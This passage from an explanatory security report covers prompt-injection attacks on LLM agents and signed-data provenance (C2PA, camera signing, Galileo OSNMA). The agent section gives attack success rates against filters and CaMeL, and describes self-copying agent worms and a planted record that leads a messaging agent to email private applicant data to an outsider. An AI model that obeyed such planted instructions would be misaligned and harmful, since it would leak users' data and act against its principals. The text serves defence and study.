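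The instructions in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* also moved between different agent frameworks unchanged. Newer models may be harder to infect. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), a warning about self-propagating ideas in the agent's standing instructions gave some protection, and stronger Claude models behaved as though they always had such a warning. Messages without a clear request to be passed on soon died out. This helps the defender, since the request makes a message easier to recognise. But an attacker who needs to deceive only one agent, once, has no reason to include such a request.

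### Trained resistance and content filters

The simplest defences change the text that the model reads. The developer marks which parts are trusted, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. Other developers train the model on examples of prompt injection until it ignores them, or use a separate filter to remove suspicious text before the model reads it.

These defences do well against a fixed collection of old attacks, but, as with patterned glasses, an attacker who adapts to the defence is a harder test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences, including some against users who try to obtain forbidden answers. Their programs proposed many wordings, scored the results and revised the best ones. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with a much weaker attacker, who learned only how often each wording worked and had six rounds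 to improve it.

| Defence | Attacker's means | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking trusted text, or repeating the user's request | Long search | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Training the model to ignore instructions in data | Long search | 2% | 96% |
| First filter | Six rounds | 0% | 28.0% |
| Second filter | Six rounds | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Third filter | Six rounds | 7.2% | 15.4% |

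The filter results are for the small 2024 model, which followed 52.4% of the adaptive attacks when it had no defence. Nasr and colleagues used other models and an attacker who could see the filter's confidence score. They got past the first filter in 71% of cases and the third in more than 90%. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people. In a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, and at least one participant succeeded in every scenario.

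A real attacker may get fewer tries and less feedback. Results also depend heavily on the model. With a Google model from 2025, the first filter let through 4.6% of the six-round attacks, and a recent Anthropic model with no defence followed 0.3% of the fixed attacks. Training models to resist attacks is therefore worthwhile, though *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks defeated each of eight defences more than half the time.

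Filters can also remove text that the agent needs. With two of the three filters in the table, every model completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks. *MINE* (2026) presents a newer filter that kept accuracy at 85% under an adaptive attack on short documents, with 4.8% of attacks succeeding. On longer documents, accuracy was 65% and 23.2% of attacks succeeded. The filter struck a better balance than two rival defences, which blocked most attacks but left fewer than one in ten questions about the short documents answered correctly. However, the same people designed the filter and the attack, and Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that others may find a better attack.

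Checks on a system's output may be more reliable. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the attacker typed instructions directly instead of hiding them in data. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, the strongest after about 250 rounds, but a filter on the output prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. The filter's task was to detect a secret in outgoing text, which is easier than deciding whether an order for paper is legitimate.

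### Keeping data from choosing the actions

A more radical approach is to plan the task before reading any untrusted data. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan. For the paper order, it would work like this:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but not the price list. It writes a short program that gets the list, extracts the prices, selects the lowest and orders 40 boxes.
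2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the list.
3. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the list and returns the suppliers' names and prices.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before every tool call, it checks these labels against the owner's rules and allows or blocks the call.

The line about 400 boxes cannot change the quantity, because the user's figure of 40 is already in the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that separating the two models does not stop an attacker from altering the data that go into a correctly chosen tool call. The labels address this danger. For example, a rule might forbid sending private data to an address that came from a web page.

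CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences in Ma and colleagues' test, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed. Measurements made since *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) make it hard to accept that paper's description of performance with CaMeL as "comparable" to performance without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, tested it on 112 industrial tasks with five models. It lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

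Most of the failures occurred because the planning model has to decide everything in advance. Suppose the price list refers the reader to a second document for A's prices. An ordinary agent would open that document, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already allows for this. The better results with stronger models suggest that failures will become less common as models get better at anticipating such cases.

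### When one agent's data become another's orders

CaMeL protects a single agent, but the protection can disappear when agents work together. In one experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained a false instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model took the false instruction as genuine and added the email to its program.

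All three agents used CaMeL, and nobody had tampered with the messages between them. The researchers solved the problem by splitting each message into an instruction and any data that came from tools. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instruction, and the tool data keeps its labels.

They tested this on 949 attack cases for each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately and none with the two-part messages. Two older models account for most of the 12.9%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this test cannot show whether CaMeL makes that model any safer. The attacks were also fixed. The stronger argument for two-part messages is that they block the attack route by design, provided that the interpreter labels everything correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the interpreter can miss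 some indirect ways untrusted data influence a value.

### Permissions and human approval

An owner can limit the damage by giving the agent fewer powers. The owner might cap the purchasing agent's spending at €1,000 per order, restrict it to approved suppliers and block it from sending email. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they work even if the attacker completely controls what the model writes.

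Fixed permissions must still allow whatever the job requires. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an attacker using an agent that is allowed to send email to send confidential data in a plausible message. Setting narrower permissions for each request helps. Progent, one of the defences in Ma and colleagues' test, works out which tool calls the user's request needs and blocks the rest. It reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on the small 2024 model from 52.4% to 7.7%, and it lowered the completion rate by no more than seven points on any model. For many agents, Progent may be a better trade-off than CaMeL.

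Human approval suits actions that are expensive or hard to undo. Ordinary software should copy the order from the tool call to the approval screen. If the agent writes a summary instead, a false instruction can change the summary as well as the order. People who approve many routine orders may become careless, like staff who review identity checks.

### Authenticated connections

If agents encrypt their messages and verify who sent them, the outsider in He and colleagues' study can no longer read or alter those messages in transit. The next section explains the keys and signatures this requires. Each agent also needs a list of what every other agent may ask for, since a message can be proven to come from the stock-control agent even if that agent isn't allowed to order paper.

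Authentication would not have helped in the job application experiment, where every message came from the agent that claimed to have sent it. It would not stop instructions that copy themselves either, because each agent that repeats one is a genuine member of the system. Labelling the origin of every message can reduce their spread considerably when combined with other defences, according to *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, but the label has to identify where the content came from as well as which agent sent it last.

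### Which defences stop a false price

Most of these defences aim at false instructions. The table applies them to both versions of the altered price list.

| Defence | Added line ordering 400 boxes from B | A's price changed from €20 to €26 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained resistance or a content filter | Often ignored or removed, less often if the attacker adapts | Accepted, since it looks like any other price |
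| CaMeL | Cannot change the quantity | Accepted, and the program selects B |
| Spending limit of €1,000 | Blocked at €9,600 | Allowed at €960 |
| Human approval | Obvious to an attentive person | Visible only to someone who knows A's real price |
| Authenticated connection to the list's owner | Stops a change on the way, but not one by the owner | The same |

Under CaMeL, too, the added line could do harm by causing the second model to report a false price for A, which would lead the program to choose B. But the attacker would be supplying a false fact rather than a false instruction, which limits the damage to €160 instead of €8,800.

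Catching the false price requires information from outside the list. Ordinary software could compare each price with last month's invoice and hold any order where a price has risen by more than 10%. A's jump from €20 to €26 is a rise of 30%, so the order would wait until somebody had asked A for a quotation. An attacker who knew the limit could not redirect this order by staying within it, because A's price would have to rise by more than 20% to exceed B's €24.

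Asking more agents does not help if they all read the same altered list, because their answers will agree, just as false meter readings can agree with each other. To catch the change, at least one agent would have to get A's price from another source.

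## Signed data: what it proves and what it cannot

Authentication can show who sent data and that nobody has changed it since, and cameras, phones, passports and satellites all rely on it. But an authenticated connection would not have protected the purchasing agent from a false price entered by the list's real owner.

### Authentication codes and signatures

Suppose a security camera and its recorder share a secret key k, a long random number. They can protect a message m, such as one video frame, with a message authentication code (MAC):

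1. The camera calculates a tag t = MAC(k, m), a short number that depends on every part of the key and the message.
2. It sends m and t together.
3. The recorder calculates MAC(k, m) from the message it received and compares the result with t.

If somebody on the network changes a single pixel, the tags no longer match. Without k, the attacker can only guess the right tag, and a 128-bit tag has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. But a MAC requires both ends to hold the same key, so the recorder's owner could have produced any of the tags. The tags therefore do not prove to a court that the video came from the camera.

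A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The private key stays in the camera, and anyone may have the public key. The camera first reduces the message to a hash, h = H(m), a number of fixed length that changes completely if the message changes at all. In a simplified version of RSA, a widely used method, the signature σ and the receiver's check are

σ = hᵈ mod n

σᵉ mod n = h

where d is the private key, n and e form the public key, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Take n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. For a hash of 4, 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16, so the signature is 16. The receiver calculates 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 and matches the hash. If an attacker changes the message and its hash becomes 5, the check fails. Real values of n have more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to work out d from the public key at that size.

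The receiver also needs to know whose public key it has. A certificate authority, an organisation that the receiver already trusts, signs a statement, called a certificate, that the key belongs to a particular device or company.

### Keeping out old data

Yesterday's video still has a valid signature today. To stop a replay, the server can send a random number, called a challenge, which the camera must sign along with the frame. An old signature covers a different number, so the server rejects it. If the server allows two seconds for the answer, any signature it accepts is at most two seconds old.

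If the data flow in only one direction, the sender can number its messages, and the receiver can reject any number that is not higher than the last. A recorder that has accepted frame 500 will refuse a copy of frame 480. But an attacker could hold back frames 501 to 800 and deliver them in order ten seconds late. A counter therefore prevents repetition without proving when the sender made the message. A video service can use both methods, with one challenge per session and one number i per frame:

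σ = Sign(private key, H(frame, r, i))

Neither method shows where the device is. An attacker can pass the challenge to a genuine camera somewhere else and send back its answer.

### One frame on its way to a server

A phone's sensor turns light into numbers. These travel along a cable to the image processor, then through the operating system to an app, which sends them to the server. The signature's guarantee covers the data only from the point where the phone signs it.

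| Where the phone signs | What a valid signature shows | What an attacker can do earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | These numbers came from this sensor | Show the camera a mask or screen, shine a laser at it, or disturb its analogue signals |
| Operating system | This phone's system handled these pixels | Also send false pixels along the cable, or alter the system |
| App | This app received these pixels | Also use a virtual camera, or replace the pixels on their way to the app |

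*Signing Right Away* (2025), a proposal for secure cameras, explains the last row. Signing software on an untrusted device cannot verify that the pixels came from the camera's sensor, and will sign fabricated pixels just as it signs real ones.

Signing in the sensor gives the strongest guarantee. But a phone then removes noise, corrects colours and compresses the picture, and each change breaks the signature. *Signing Right Away* therefore proposes protecting the data cryptographically along the capture path and signing them in an isolated part of the processor. The receiver then has to trust that processor as well as the sensor.

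Protecting the key from theft is not enough either. Secure hardware can stop an attacker from copying a key, but an attacker with full control of the phone can still use it, according to *KeyDroid* (2025), a study of Android apps. If a phone has no secure hardware, Android stores the key in software unless the app's developer checks for this.

### Attestation on phones and in browsers

Attestation lets a server check what software a device is running. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) describes a method in which the phone's hardware creates a key tied to the app and the device. The server sends a challenge, and the phone returns a signed statement about the app's code and the state of the system. The server verifies the signature and decides whether that state is acceptable.

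Google offers app developers three verdicts on Android phones. The basic verdict shows only that a physical Android device responded, according to Android Developers' *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*. A phone whose owner has altered the operating system can still pass, and it may be responding on behalf of an emulator. The middle verdict requires a certified system that the owner has not unlocked. Since May 2025, the strong verdict has also required security updates from the past year.

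Even the strong verdict has limits. *Extending Layered Attestation* notes that current services measure software when it loads but not while it runs, so they may miss an attacker who takes control later. iProov's testers also showed that an unmodified operating system does not guarantee genuine video.

Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, consider secure signing fairly manageable on current phones but especially hard on PCs, whose owners can usually replace or modify any program, including the one that signs. A web page has no standard way to obtain a signed statement about a visitor's browser and camera. Google engineers proposed a form of browser attestation in 2023, but the company dropped it that year after critics objected that websites could use it to shut out unapproved browsers. Identity checks in a browser therefore still depend on indirect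 tests, such as timing the camera's responses.

### Signed histories of photographs

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes a specification for recording where a picture, video or sound file came from. Each record contains statements about the file, a claim that ties them to the signer, and a signature (C2PA, 2025). One statement includes a hash of the file, so that nobody can attach the record to a different file.

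Suppose a photographer's camera signs a picture and an editor then crops it. The editing program adds a second record, which lists the crop and refers to the original, and signs it with its own key. Readers can check both steps. A trusted timestamp shows that the file existed by a certain date and lets readers verify the signature after the certificate expires. C2PA states that none of this is a judgement on whether the recorded information is true.

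In October 2023 Leica released the first consumer camera that signs its photographs, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Google's Pixel 10 phones followed in 2025 and sign every JPEG taken with the built-in camera app (Lynch and Hanna, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, 2025). Canon planned to introduce its system for news organisations in May 2026, at first in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, with two supported cameras. In December 2026 Sony opened its verification service to individual photographers with any of ten models (Mynavi News, *ソニー、写真が実際にカメラで撮影されたことを証明する「Camera Verify」。個人でも利用可能に*, 2026). It had already added video for selected news organisations (TV Technology, *Key Components of Sony’s Camera Authenticity Solution Now Support Video*).

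The devices guarantee different things. Sony's cameras also record depth, which helps show that the photographer pointed the camera at a three-dimensional scene rather than a screen or print. Canon takes the capture time from the camera's own clock and does not guarantee its accuracy. The Pixel 10 has a clock that its user cannot change, so it can sign a trusted time without an internet connection.

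Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, carried out what they call the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA, and found serious weaknesses around the cryptography:

- The signed data do not refer to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it without detection.
- The specification lets a signer leave parts of a file unprotected. The researchers changed the location stored in a certified phone's photograph, and a checking program displayed the false one.
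- A picture from an Arizona government trial passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

They advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. Version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of their suggestions in January 2026, but they say version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. Young and colleagues work for Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, and are more optimistic about the standard. But they too conclude that an ordinary offline camera cannot provide high-confidence records without secure hardware.

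A missing record proves very little. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, and most cameras never create one.

### The Nikon certificates

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that added C2PA signatures to its Z6III camera. Within days the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure function would accept a picture from an uncertified camera and sign the result. Nikon suspended the service, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported on 5 September. Horshack later made his camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

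The signature on the pug image was mathematically valid, but the camera had signed an image that didn't come from its own sensor. Anyone who checked the signature would wrongly conclude that the camera had photographed the scene.

After the service was suspended, cameras that already had certificates could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Nikon therefore told users in September that it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation of Horshack's certificate to November.

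Revocation works only if the program that verifies a picture also checks whether the certificate has been revoked. C2PA makes this check optional, partly for privacy, because an online query can reveal which certificate somebody is checking. PetaPixel found that the available programs did not run the check by default. Golaszewski and colleagues report that more than six months after the revocation, one certified program still showed the signature on an AI-generated image as valid, another showed it as invalid, and neither mentioned that Nikon had revoked the certificate. They recommend making the check compulsory and using downloadable lists of revoked certificates, which reveal less about the user.

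Honest photographers also lost their proof of origin, because Nikon told them they could no longer use the credentials on their existing pictures as evidence. Accepting signatures from before a certain date would not have helped, because the flaw had existed since the launch.

### Authenticated satellite signals

Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, has authenticated its free public signal since 24 July 2025, the date that the European Commission's *How Galileo OSNMA helps counter GNSS spoofing* (2025) gives for the official start. The service, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), combines MACs with signatures because the satellites have little room for extra data. In simplified form:

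1. A satellite broadcasts its orbit and clock data, followed by a tag made with a key Kᵢ that it has not yet revealed.
2. About half a minute later, it broadcasts Kᵢ.
3. The receiver hashes the new key and checks that H(Kᵢ) = Kᵢ₋₁, the previous key. Galileo's operator has signed the key at the start of this chain.
4. The receiver uses Kᵢ to check the tag.

Once Kᵢ is public, anyone can make tags with it, but receivers no longer accept new messages that use it. This protection requires the receiver's clock to be roughly right. If the clock runs several minutes slow, an attacker can forge a message with a key that has already expired.

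The tag authenticates the contents of the message, but a receiver calculates its position from the time at which each signal arrives. Suppose an attacker picks up the genuine signals with an antenna at position x_A and rebroadcasts them with a total delay of δ. The distance that the receiver measures to satellite i, at position sᵢ, is then

ρᵢ = ‖x_A − sᵢ‖ + c(b + δ)

where c is the speed of light and b is the error of the receiver's clock. This has the same form as the ordinary positioning equation, so the receiver calculates that it is at the attacker's antenna and that its clock is wrong by b + δ. Every tag is valid.

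From one kilometre away, the rebroadcast adds at least 3.3 microseconds. A receiver that has been tracking its clock closely may detect the jump, but one that has just been switched on has nothing to compare it with. *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, from the EU's space agency (EUSPA), describes authenticated signals as unpredictable and "difficult to replay". Unpredictability helps because an attacker has to copy the signals as they arrive rather than prepare them in advance, but the tags do not authenticate the arrival time. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) restricts the service to uses that do not affect human safety, unless certified additional systems support it.

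### Six attacks with a valid signature

| Attack | What a valid signature would establish | Does signing stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | A particular camera took the picture | No, the camera really did photograph the mask |
| Morph | The passport office issued this photograph | No, the office signed the blended face |
| Injected video | The signer handled these images | Yes if the sensor signs, often not if the app does |
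| Lidar spoofing | A particular lidar recorded these points | No, the attacker's light reached a genuine sensor |
| Dishonest vehicle | An enrolled car sent the report | No, its owner can falsify the data before the car signs |
| Altered agent message | A particular agent sent this text | Yes if somebody changes it on the way, no if the sender was itself deceived |

Signing stops changes made after the data is signed. Signing closer to the source can help against vehicles that send false data. For example, if a tamper-resistant lidar signed its own data points, the car's owner could no longer edit them in software, but could still aim a laser at the lidar.

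Signatures can also help investigators after an attack. If an enrolled car reports a vehicle and data from other cars show that it was not there, the signature ties the false report to the enrolled car's key, and the authority can revoke that car's certificate.

### Old devices, lost keys and privacy

Google estimated that requiring recent updates would reduce the number of strong verdicts by about 14.5% on phones with Android 13 or later. A bank with a million customers who previously passed would turn away about 145,000 of them if it rejected everyone who now failed, mostly because their phones were out of date. Android Developers suggests the milder policy of putting people with less trusted devices through additional checks.

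Some people install a different operating system on their phones, and strict rules exclude those phones even when the system is secure. GrapheneOS makes one such system, so it has an interest in apps accepting them. Its *Attestation compatibility guide* shows that an app can do so by checking the hardware's own attestation against a list of approved system keys. Somebody has to update that list as new phones appear.

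Every key also needs an owner who can issue, replace and revoke it. If a manufacturer goes out of business, there may be nobody to renew the certificates of cameras that still work. Archives need signatures to remain verifiable for years. Golaszewski and colleagues note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, but some signed files became unverifiable within months.

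If a phone signs every photo with the same key, somebody can link a photo posted anonymously to one posted under the owner's name. The Pixel 10 prevents this by using a new key and certificate for each photo. Lynch and Hanna, who work for Google, say that the certificate authority verifies the phone and the app without learning who the user is. Users still have to trust Google not to log identifying details such as their IP addresses.

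### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their use, and to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour or output by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of training data and inputs designed to cause model errors. This covers backdoors and adversarial glasses. The provider must choose measures that suit the risk, but the Act does not require them to include signatures.

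The Act's rules for high-risk systems do not cover many of the systems that attackers deceive with false data. The Act lists remote biometric identification, such as searching for faces in a crowd, as high-risk. It exempts systems that only verify that a person is who they claim to be, so a bank's face comparison is not high-risk under that heading. The list also includes AI used as a safety component in electricity supply. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval rules, and Article 15 affects them only through later legislation under those rules.

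The high-risk duties for the listed uses, such as remote biometric identification and electricity supply, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also postponed the duties for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028.
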